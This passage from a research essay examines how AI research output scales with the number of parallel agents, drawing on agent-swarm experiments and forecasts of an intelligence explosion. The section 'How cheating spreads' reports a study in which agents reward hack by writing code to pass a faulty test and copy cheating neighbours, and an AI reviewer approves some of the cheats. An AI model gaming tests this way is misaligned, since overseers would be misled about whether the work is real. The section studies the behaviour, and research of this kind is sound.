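The studies also differ in whether an extra agent adds resources. In the Wang and AIRA2 experiments, each agent comes with its own chips, so the slope measures how output changes when agents and chips increase together, which is closer to returns to scale. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an extra agent adds no resources, so the slope measures the loss from splitting a fixed budget among more agents. Neither slope is the exponent a forecaster needs for a lab whose agents multiply faster than its chips.

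Counting completed tasks would avoid the limit set by a maximum score. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this in a game where the possible output grows in proportion to the number of agents. Teams completed between 6 and 79 per cent of the possible output, depending on the model, but every team had ten agents, so the results don't show how output changes with team size.

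### Where the tests agree

Five of the tasks in the Wang experiment have no maximum score, such as one that measures how many operations code completes per millisecond. These tasks help test whether the slope falls for reasons other than a cap on the score, though there may still be a physical limit on how fast code can run or how stiff a beam can be. The table gives their exponents, calculated from the first table in this section.

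| Task | Alone, 1 to 10 | Alone, 10 to 100 | In teams, 1 to 10 | In teams, 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater source | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Chip code, attention layer | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Chip code, vision network | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Chip code, text decoding | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Beam design | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The exponent falls in every row, both for agents working alone and for teams. On the seven tasks with a top mark, it also falls on all of them for lone agents and on six for teams. The AIRA2 results follow the same pattern. After 24 hours, going from one agent to four raised the percentile rank by 14 points, and going from four to eight raised it by less than one.

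The tests with automatic scoring also mostly agree that a small group that shares its findings beats the same number of agents working alone. Organisation therefore affects the exponent, which from 10 to 100 agents averages 0.05 for lone agents and 0.11 for parallel teams across the five tasks. The team figure mixes two kinds of growth, because the first tenfold step enlarges one team and the second adds nine more teams.

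Even so, the average exponent for teams halves, from 0.23 in the first tenfold increase in agents to 0.11 in the second. If it stayed at 0.11 from a hundred agents to a million, these scores would rise another 2.8-fold. If it halved again with every tenfold increase, they would rise 1.3-fold. Two increases are too few to tell which pattern would hold.

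## What do runs with hundreds to ten thousand agents show?

Output still rises beyond a hundred agents, but slowly. In a controlled comparison from 2026, 1,024 agents passed 8 per cent more tests than 128 agents on the same programming task. AI companies have run groups of several hundred agents for a week, and a group of about 10,000 solved a famous mathematical problem. The companies did not publish results for the same problems with other numbers of agents, so an exponent can't be calculated from these runs.

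### A thousand agents on one program

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of up to 1,024 agents rebuild software from scratch. The agents could run the original program but could not see its code or use the internet, and hidden tests scored the copy after six hours. The tasks were the five hardest in ProgramBench, one of the two benchmarks in the subagent experiment by Lyu and colleagues. Every agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the same instructions, and none was in charge. Each agent chose a piece of work, announced it on a shared board, and merged its finished code into the common version.

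| Task | Agents | Tests passed | Exponent since the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five programs | 1 | 19.3% | |
| Average of five programs | 8 | 20.7% | 0.03 |
| Average of five programs | 32 | 26.5% | 0.18 |
| Average of five programs | 128 | 28.8% | 0.06 |
| pandoc only | 1 | 33.9% | |
| pandoc only | 128 | 50.9% | 0.08 |
| pandoc only | 1,024 | 55.1% | 0.04 |

The 100 per cent maximum can't explain these low exponents, because even the best score was far below it. But the remaining tests may be harder than those already passed, which would slow a team down even if its agents never interfered with one another. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the exponent halved after 128 agents. It also fell, from 0.06 to 0.04, when calculated from the share of tests still failed. However, Zhan and colleagues describe no repeat runs, and the exponents for the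 five programs vary so much that the fall on pandoc could be noise.

Adding agents improved speed more than it improved the final score. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests at the half-hour check, while a team of eight reached that level at the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives an exponent of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because the checks were half an hour apart.

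The experimenters started one agent every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 started about an hour and three quarters into the run. Total working time therefore rose about sevenfold, rather than eightfold, between 128 and 1,024 agents, which leaves the exponent at about 0.04.

The shared board would become a problem in much larger teams. Each new note goes to every other agent, and most notes are limited to 100 characters. If 1,024 agents each posted one 100-character note an hour, each would have to read about 25,000 tokens an hour (a token is about four characters of text). With 10,000 agents, each would have to read about 250,000 tokens an hour, nearly as much as the 272,000 that each agent could take in at once. The consistency term in Gunther's law represents this extra reading. A much larger team would need to split the board or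 filter the notes.

### An older network of more than a thousand agents

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) arranged copies of GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated, in networks of 1 to 64 points. One agent at each point wrote or revised an answer, and one agent on each link criticised it. A fully linked network of 64 points needs 64 writers and 2,016 critics, or 2,080 agents. Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and in most networks levelled off at about a hundred agents.

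The quality measure averaged four scores that each have a maximum, so it had to level off eventually. The agents also worked largely in sequence, because each writer revised drafts from earlier points. In the fully linked network, every point had to wait for all the points before it. The experiment therefore shows how many rounds of revision improve an answer, but provides little evidence about what 2,080 agents could do at the same time.

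### Cursor's coding swarms

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, ran some of the largest agent teams of early 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first attempt in which agents of equal rank recorded who was doing what in a shared file, which they locked while updating it. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gives the pace as that of one to three agents. The exponent is 0.37 if 20 agents produce as much as three, and zero if they produce only as much as one. Under Amdahl's law, the pace of two or three agents would mean that 30 to 47 per cent of the work was serial.

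Cursor then gave the agents a hierarchy. A planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which do the same. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, and reports to the planner that requested it. With an earlier version of this hierarchy, the agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls over the week.

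Lin writes that thousands of agents worked together, but most runs peaked at several hundred at once, so N was several hundred. Lin also reports "linear scaling of token throughput", which would mean an exponent of 1 for the amount of text the models processed. Token throughput measures effort rather than output, and Cursor did not publish the browser's quality at different team sizes.

The bottlenecks that Cursor found are the kinds that queueing models predict:

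- A single agent that checked and merged everyone's work held up hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it.
- When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor accepted some errors instead. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, but gives no figure.
- Hundreds of agents compiling the same large program overloaded the disk. A later run that divided the program into many separate packages worked several times as fast.

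Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compares Cursor's old swarm design with a new one on the task of rebuilding the SQLite database from its manual, using the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new swarms passed 73 to 85 per cent of a hidden test suite, while the old ones passed 11 to 77 per cent.

Counting commits or lines of code would have given the opposite ranking. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace. Most of these were probably wasted, because the old swarm had more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashes between different agents' changes), compared with fewer than 1,000 for the new one. More than 1,100 agents edited the file with the most conflicts. In another pair of runs, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

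If duplicated work and conflicts grow with the number of agents, commits can rise faster than useful output. Any exponent calculated from commits or lines of code, including the ones for open-source projects, may therefore overstate the growth in useful output.

### OpenAI's mathematics runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run that produced the proof and a smaller run on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

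| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | nearly 100 | about 10,000 |
| Duration | about 50 hours | about 88 hours |
| Agent-hours, if every agent ran throughout | about 5,000 | about 880,000 |
| Messages between agents | not published | 2.7 million |
| Output tokens | not published | about 130 billion |

On average, each of the 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run sent 270 messages and wrote 13 million output tokens over 88 hours, or one message every 20 minutes and about 41 tokens a second. The agents probably did not read most of the messages. Even at 25 tokens per message, all 2.7 million messages would come to about 68 million tokens, five times as many as each agent wrote.

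The group of 10,000 worked on Navier–Stokes, while other groups worked on other problems or other versions of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. Navier–Stokes accounted for 55 per cent of all messages and 43 per cent of all tokens. If the Navier–Stokes totals include agents outside the successful group, the true averages per agent are lower.

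The number of agent-hours is also uncertain because OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after the Euler proof. If the Euler run started at the same time as the others and most of the 10,000 agents joined only after it ended, they worked on Navier–Stokes for at most about 38 hours, and the total is closer to 380,000 agent-hours.

The Navier–Stokes run had a hundred times as many agents as the Euler run, but the exponent calculated from the two depends entirely on how much harder one thinks Navier–Stokes is. If its proof counts for as much as the Euler proof, the exponent is 0. If it counts for ten times as much, the exponent is 0.5, and if a hundred times as much, it is 1.

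Knowing the relative difficulty would not be enough, because OpenAI changed more than the number of agents. It gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler proof, switched them to a better version of the model during the run, and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. OpenAI also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that its models had improved through data from two outside mathematicians who used its products while working on related problems.

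A success with 10,000 agents also shows only that 10,000 were enough, and 1,000 might have been too. OpenAI's groups varied in size, so it may have some evidence on this, but it has not published how groups of different sizes did on the same problem.

### How cheating spreads

Large teams have more chances to develop bad behavior such as reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

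In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Cheating can inflate a measured exponent. Counting submissions that passed the visible tests would have shown rising output in these networks, although the extra submissions were worthless. Larger teams are also more likely to contain at least one cheat. When agents saw no earlier work by teammates, 2 of 314 cheated. If each agent cheats independently at that rate, the chance of at least one cheat is 6 per cent in a team of ten and 99.8 per cent in a team of a thousand.

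How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the model and the task. All the agents in the networks ran GPT-5.6 Luna, and on a second problem none of 3,055 cheated. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds. Vaid did not vary the size of these networks, so the experiment can't show whether cheating would be more common in a larger one.

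Rejecting bad work does not fully solve the problem. In another test, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

### Cost curves for the NanoGPT speedrun

Trammell suggests running the test with growing populations of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

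In July 2026 METR published curves showing how agents' progress on the speedrun varied with spending. It ran one agent per model for up to five days and $10,000, including the cost of chips for experiments. METR defines an expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make the same progress. Agents make more progress than humans on budgets smaller than this, and less on larger ones. Interviews with contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement.

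The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster. Its horizon would be $120 if a 1 per cent improvement cost human researchers $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000, so the result depends heavily on a rough estimate of that cost. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added about the same improvement.

These curves show what happens when one agent spends more, not when more agents work at once. METR's runs are still useful for designing a test with many agents, because they show how much random variation in training time can make an agent's best result look better than it is. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again.

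This bias grows with the number of agents. If every solution were equally fast and the timing errors were normally distributed, the best of ten timings would look 1.54 standard deviations better than average, and the best of a thousand 3.24. So a lab could measure a positive exponent even if its agents had achieved nothing. To avoid this, it has to time each winning solution again in fresh runs.

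The record of human work on NanoGPT also suggests that it is a good problem for measuring λ. The human effort needed for each 1 per cent improvement stayed about constant while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR concludes that the difficulty exponent β was close to zero over that range, though it doubts that this would hold over a wider one. If β is near zero, diminishing returns in a test with many agents would come mostly from working in parallel rather than from the problem getting harder.

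### Could past improvements have been found separately?

Trammell's technical paper suggests a check that needs no large runs of agents. Researchers could go through past improvements to NanoGPT and work out which depended on earlier ones. Different agents could, in principle, have found at the same time any improvements that work independently, but improvements that work only in combination probably had to come one after another.

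In April 2026 METR classified 77 records from the speedrun, each with its code. A researcher could test which improvements depended on earlier ones by adding each separately to an early version of the program and comparing its effect there with its effect in the actual sequence. If the longest chain in which each improvement required the one before had 11 steps, even unlimited agents would have needed 11 rounds, and they would have found at most seven of the 77 improvements per round on average.

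The result would probably overstate how much agents could do in parallel. Two improvements may work independently even if nobody would have thought of the second without seeing the first. The records also leave out failed ideas, which take up most contributors' time. Much of the progress used methods that other researchers had already published, and METR credits these methods with a 6.7-fold speed-up out of a total of 31-fold.

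### A test that would give an exponent

A direct test would give the same problem to teams of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents for the same length of time. Tenfold steps make small changes in the exponent easier to detect than doublings. Intermediate teams of 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 would help locate a peak that falls between two of the main sizes, as one may have between 10 and 100 agents in Wang and colleagues' tests.

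Each size also needs repeat runs. In those tests, the exponent for teams fell on average from 0.23 in one tenfold step to 0.11 in the next. If results from teams of the same size vary with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, it would take about 13 runs at each size for a fall that large to be twice its standard error.

Most of the cost would come from the largest teams. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calculates that OpenAI's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent-hour if all 10,000 agents ran throughout. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". At $7.40 per agent-hour, a 24-hour run with 10,000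 agents would cost about $1.8 million, and 13 runs about $23 million. The runs with 1 to 1,000 agents would cost only about $2.6 million in total. Experiments on chips would add to this. They made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's runs.

The lab would also have to choose a measure of output. Even for NanoGPT training time, the exponent depends on whether the lab counts seconds saved or percentage improvements. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) avoids this dependence on units by comparing results from different budgets head to head and converting the odds of winning into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one side has ten times as many independent attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to hold the best one, however the scores are distributed. A tenfold increase in budget therefore adds exactly 400 points when attempts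 are independent.

By this standard, a team's members gain something from working together if a tenfold larger team wins with odds better than ten to one. Across four benchmarks, *When Agents Slow Down* found that the agents' gains from extra tokens eventually fell to 400 points or less per tenfold increase. But the odds of winning do not measure how much a team wins by, so a forecaster would also need a measure in natural units.

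The exponent also depends on the type of task. *Avalon-M1* measured how many lines of code teams wrote as a lead agent hired one to eight specialists. The exponent was 0.31 on tasks with a fixed target and 0.66 on open-ended ones. *Avalon-M1* counted only the specialists as agents, which could explain part of the shortfall from 1. If output were proportional to the size of the whole team, including the lead, this method would still give an exponent of about 0.73. A test should therefore count every agent and include both types of task.

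Finally, the lab has to look for the best way to organise the agents at each size. Cursor kept hundreds of agents busy with a hierarchy, but a test of twenty agents with a shared lock would have suggested that it had reached a ceiling. If a lab uses the best arrangement for ten agents at every size, it will mostly measure where that arrangement stops working well. It should try several arrangements on practice problems and test only the best one on new problems, because an arrangement chosen from many noisy trials will look better than it is. The search should also be equally thorough at every size. Trying arrangements costs little with ten agents but is very expensive with 10,000, so large teams are likely to end up with worse ones, which would make the exponent look lower than it is.

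Trammell would repeat the whole test with better coordination tools to see how far they raise the number of agents beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. A single series of runs would give the exponent only for today's tools.

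## How far can human data be carried over to AI agents?

Human data suggest a range of starting values for λ, but they offer little support for extending any of those values to a million AI agents. Forecasts that do so rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Records of human work reveal λ.
2. AI agents combine their work as people do, so the same λ applies to them.
3. λ keeps its value far beyond the range of N in the records.

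If all three claims are true, a lab that goes from 100 agents to a million raises its output by a factor of 10,000^λ. All three are doubtful, and the claim that λ stays constant has the least evidence.

### What the human records provide

Most human records give only the ratio λ/β, and the most precise separate estimate of λ, 0.39, comes from tests on a chess program. In AI research, the measures of output are also weak, according to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, because they rely on average growth rates and assume that software improves at a constant pace. A sudden advance, such as the arrival of reasoning models, does not show up clearly in them.

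The growth rates that the post takes from AI labs imply a λ/β of about 0.96 for researchers and computing power combined. But computing power accounts for about two thirds of that combined input, so the ratio for researchers alone is about 0.3. A forecaster who uses the combined ratio when adding agents but no chips overstates the return about threefold.

### Why copies might work together better than people

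*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that groups of AIs might become more intelligent than any single model, much as groups of people achieve more than individuals by working in parallel and pooling different skills. But it lists scaling laws for groups of AIs as future research, so the comparison with human groups is an assumption. Some differences between agents and people should raise the exponent.

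New copies of a model need little of the training that slows human newcomers. Trammell points out that they can start with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. This saves the same amount per newcomer whatever the team's size, so it hardly changes the exponent. Each person in a larger team spends more effort finding out what colleagues have done, so sharing exact copies of work could affect the exponent more, although agents still have to read the logs.

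Copies of a model also have the same ability, however many a lab runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Ekerdt and Wu's argument that the falling average ability of human researchers accounts for about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect, and infers that λ should be closer to 1 for AI. Halving the gap between the paper's λ of 0.75 and 1 gives about 0.88. A 10,000-fold increase in agents would then raise output about 3,200-fold instead of 1,000-fold. This applies only if the lab adds copies of one model, because filling spare chips with cheaper, weaker models would lower average ability.

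Human researchers compete for credit, and some leave to found rival companies that repeat the same work in secret. Trammell expects that AI models will not be tempted to leave, and notes that in some growth models this would greatly speed up technological progress. Rival labs would still duplicate one another's work, but if the number of labs stays the same while each lab's agents multiply, that duplication takes a roughly constant share of output and does not lower the exponent. Among humans, the number of rival organisations presumably grew along with the number of researchers, so a λ estimated from human data may include a loss that would not grow with the number of agents.

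### Why they might work together worse

Copies of the same model share blind spots. Trammell writes that even if every copy of a current model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's question-answering tests, thirty debating copies gave about as much variety as one or two.

A new employee also brings a different education and different habits, whereas a new copy of an agent starts with the same knowledge as the existing copies. A copy can specialise by filling its context with different files, but it cannot draw on ten years of experience in another field. One agent already has much of the knowledge that a human team would spread across several specialists, so a second agent adds less than a second person would. The gains from specialisation that can push a small human team's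 exponent above 1 may therefore be smaller among agents.

The least certain difference is time. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide and recombine their work, has usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers mattered more. He treats effective research input as limited by whichever of the two is scarcer. In its simplest form,

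E = min(N, N_max)

where E is effective research input and N_max is the largest number of researchers that current tools can keep usefully busy. If N has always been below N_max, the human record contains no information about where N_max lies. Suppose it is 10,000 for some lab, and the lab goes from 1,000 agents to a million. Its effective input rises tenfold, not a thousandfold, so with λ = 0.5 its output rises 3.2-fold instead of 32-fold.

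Trammell's claim about the past is a judgement, and agents may improve their own tools faster than human institutions ever did. But they would have to improve them about as fast as the lab adds agents.

### Could developers make agents differ?

Labs can reduce correlation by mixing models from several developers, and Trammell expects that fine-tuning and continual learning (training that goes on while a model works) could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. To see what this would do to the exponent, suppose a lab has M kinds of agent. Agents of the same kind have correlated errors, while agents of different kinds make independent errors. With many agents of each kind, the effective number of agents is

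N_eff ≈ M/ρ

where ρ is the correlation within a kind. Going from one kind to five multiplies N_eff by five, but if the lab then stays at five kinds, N_eff stays where it is however many agents it adds. The exponent rises only if M grows with N. If a hundred times as many agents come in ten times as many kinds, N_eff grows with an exponent of 0.5.

Mixing commercial models can't make a large group of agents as varied as a large group of people, because there are few good models and, as Bertalanič and Fortuna found, their errors overlap. Agents that each learned from separate experience might keep diverging, as people do, but nobody has shown this at scale.

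Training agents differently to increase variety would also make them somewhat harder to coordinate. Copies coordinate easily partly because they are identical, so one can take over another's work with the same context.

### A better starting point does not change the slope

Agents may turn out to coordinate much better than people. Trammell expects a large one-time jump of this kind when machines take over research, but adds that "a large jump is not the same as an infinite ceiling". In the power law Y = aN^λ, a one-time jump raises a but not λ, so the line on a chart with logarithmic axes moves up without changing slope.

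If λ is 0.4, a fivefold increase in a raises output as much as a 56-fold increase in agents, since 56^0.4 is about 5. But going from 100 agents to a million still multiplies output by about 40, as it did before the improvement.

Better coordination changes the slope only if it makes the loss grow more slowly as agents are added. Halving the time it takes to write each message does not do that if every agent still has to write to every other agent, but limiting each agent to writing to ten others might. An experiment that compares a hundred people with a hundred agents cannot measure λ, however large the agents' advantage, because it does not vary N.

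### Which values do forecasters use?

Forecasters have proposed values of λ for AI research from about 0.2 to 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses the highest value, following Bloom and colleagues, and calls it conservative. At λ = 0.75, a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up progress about 30-fold.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has since lowered his median for λ to about 0.4, and says that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the Stockfish estimate, sees some evidence for values as low as 0.2. For the team sizes that matter, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts his median at about 0.55 and considers 0.4 plausible. The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland works on, forecasts when AI will automate its own development. It uses a λ of 0.5, taking the square root of the increase in parallel labour.

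METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with fewer parameters than the AI Futures Model. The exponents on labour and computing power add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour accounts for 12 to 35 per cent of that total, so the exponent on labour alone is about 0.1 to 0.35. The author, Thomas Kwa, describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other forecasts and from asking around.

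| Forecaster | Exponent | Output gain from 1,000 times the workers |
|---|---|---|
| METR (labour alone, chips fixed) | 0.1 to 0.35 | 2× to 11× |
| Besiroglu, as Davidson reports | as low as 0.2 | 4× |
| Davidson | 0.4 | 16× |
| AI Futures Model | 0.5 | 32× |
| Greenblatt | 0.55 | 45× |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 178× |

Part of the disagreement is over what the exponent measures. METR's range looks like the lowest in the table, but its combined exponent of 0.8 to 1 is higher than anyone else's λ. Davidson and Greenblatt may also have meant different quantities. Greenblatt was asking how much less useful extra workers are than faster ones, and thought Davidson's number might also include the shortage of chips. If labour's share of research is 0.7, a λ of 0.55 gives an exponent of 0.39 on labour alone, which is close to Davidson's 0.4.

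### A thousand researchers or one fast one

Greenblatt objects to λ = 0.4 because it implies that a thousand OpenAI researchers of average skill would achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4 ≈ 16). At λ = 0.2, one researcher working four times as fast would match the thousand. Greenblatt finds this implausible, and most people who have worked in a large lab would probably agree.

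The best reply, which Greenblatt largely accepts, is that the exponent of 0.4 describes the effect of enlarging a team that is already big. Then a thousand researchers do as much as a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. The exponent can be higher in smaller teams. If it is 0.8 from one researcher to a hundred and 0.4 from a hundred to a thousand, a thousand researchers do as much as one working a hundred times as fast.

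This preserves 0.4 as a local exponent, but only by letting the exponent vary with team size. If λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as a team grows to a thousand, a forecaster has no obvious reason to expect it to stop falling there. The objection shows that 0.4 is too low for the whole range from one researcher upward, but 0.4 could still be too high for a million agents.

A low λ also makes speed more valuable. If a lab can run 100 agents at ten times the speed instead of 1,000 at normal speed, the smaller group produces 10^(1−λ) times as much, or about four times as much at λ = 0.4. The real gain would be smaller, because fast agents use chips less efficiently and still have to wait for experiments.

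*The Novelty Bottleneck* goes further, arguing that insight is fundamentally serial. On this view, adding copies does not help produce it, but an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could fit a year of such work into a few days. The claim about copies is too strong in general, since separate agents can test different ideas at once and a lab can keep the best.

### Slow corporations

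Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three imaginary AI companies that each use the same total computing power. It does not estimate λ from data.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Skill | median employee of a leading AI company | typical mix at a leading AI company | the world's best |

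NormalCorp resembles a leading AI lab of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents a lab with 200,000 agents that each think 50 times as fast as a person, so each gets 50 years of working time per calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, with an even larger increase in staff, so anyone who accepts that guess should expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

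The comparison depends on two steps, from 800 to 4,000 people and from 4,000 to 200,000, changing output by roughly the same factor. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these staff numbers to fit an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, so each changes output by a factor of about three. With an exponent of 0.7 throughout, the second step would change output by a factor of 15.

Extra staff therefore explain little of Greenblatt's guess of a 20-fold gain. If progress were proportional to thinking time, working 50 times faster would give a 50-fold gain by itself, and better researchers would add more. A total of only 20 means Greenblatt already expects the fixed supply of chips to remove most of the benefit.

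One reason to doubt the symmetry is that today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp has about 625,000 top-end chips per employee, and nobody has had to learn how to use that many. A company that had always had that ratio would have automated more of its experiments and would do much better than one that switched to it suddenly. This weakens the intuition that SlowCorp would fail, and therefore the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp. It also suggests that a lab which suddenly acquires 200,000 agents may at first use them badly.

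Greenblatt and Lifland answer a different doubt, that returns might start to diminish at exactly today's level of labour. They imagine aliens 50 times slower than people, who would have just as much reason to expect little gain from moving up to human speed. They argue that the aliens' doubts and ours deserve equal weight unless someone can show that human labs are near an absolute limit. This is a fair argument about speed and skill, but it is less useful for large N, because Greenblatt and Lifland already allow for falling returns to extra staff.

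They also assume that agents have overcome any lack of "cognitive diversity". Without that assumption, a thousand research groups might each produce the same 20 insights. The thought experiment is a reason to expect fast agents to speed up research, but the exponents in it are inputs that Greenblatt and Lifland chose.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of λ at today's team sizes would not determine which formula to extend to larger teams. Suppose the largest team in a study is ten times the size of the smallest and produces five times as much. Three formulas would match the output of both teams exactly.

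| Workers, as a multiple of the smallest team | Constant exponent of 0.7 | Exponent that starts at 0.75 and falls by 0.1 per tenfold increase | Amdahl's law, 11 per cent serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 63 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,849 | 501 | 9 |

Over the measured range, predictions from a falling exponent differ from those of a constant exponent by at most 3 per cent, and predictions from Amdahl's law differ by at most 14 per cent. But at a million times the size of the smallest team, the highest prediction is about 1,750 times the lowest.

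If a fit of the power law gives λ = 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05, the 95 per cent interval is 0.6 to 0.8, which implies a gain of 4,000 to 63,000 times at the top of the table. Both alternatives lie far outside this range, because the interval covers only the noise in the slope, on the assumption that the power law is correct. With 25 times as much data of the same kind, the range would shrink to 12,000 to 21,000, but the forecast would be no more reliable if the exponent falls.

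*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, includes a logarithmic alternative to its power law relating research effort to growth, which it credits to Trammell. Both functions have a local exponent of 0.75 today, and the comparison ignores the growing difficulty of research. After one doubling of research effort, growth is 1.68 times today's rate under the power law and 1.52 times under the logarithm. After a 10-million-fold increase, the paper's conservative scenario for a decade of AI growth, growth is 178,000 times today's rate under the power law and about 13 times under the logarithm. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether AI would speed up technological progress tenfold, and concede that under the logarithm the case "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas get harder to find.

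Forecasters still usually vary λ but keep the formula. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, allows any λ above 0 and up to 1 but holds it constant however large research output becomes. Trying several values of λ reduces some of the error from assuming a constant exponent, since a low constant exponent can approximate a falling one over a limited range. However, no single value fits the whole curve if the exponent changes.

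A forecaster can instead assign a probability to each formula. With 40 per cent on the constant exponent in the table, 35 per cent on the falling exponent and 25 per cent on Amdahl's law, the average predicted gain at a millionfold increase is about 6,500, and the median is 501. The average depends almost entirely on the probability given to the constant exponent, because the other two formulas contribute less than 3 per cent of it. Forecasters who report only the average can therefore seem to predict enormous gains even when they think such gains are less likely than not.

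A few measurements at a thousand times the smallest team size would change those probabilities faster than more measurements within the original tenfold range, because the formulas predict gains of 126, 63 and 9 at that size. Within the tenfold range, the balance between the constant and the falling exponent would shift especially slowly.

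## What would a falling exponent change in forecasts of AI progress?

A falling exponent would shrink the jump in research output a lab gets from automating its research, and it could turn a runaway acceleration into a temporary one. Forecasts of runaway acceleration depend on a loop in which agents improve AI software and better software lets the same chips run more agents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

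### The feedback loop

Suppose agents do all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many agents. The number of researchers, L, then rises in proportion to A. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows, the idea production function dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β) becomes, apart from a constant,

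dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, or its pace for short, which is A^(λ−β).

- If λ/β is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity on a finite date.
- If λ/β equals 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate.
- If λ/β is below 1, growth slows down.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. Forecasters take the date when the equation predicts infinite efficiency as a sign that the equation stops applying before then.

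Tadepalli lists most of the published estimates of λ/β, including those by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*) and by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| Estimate | Based on | Central λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | several fields of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
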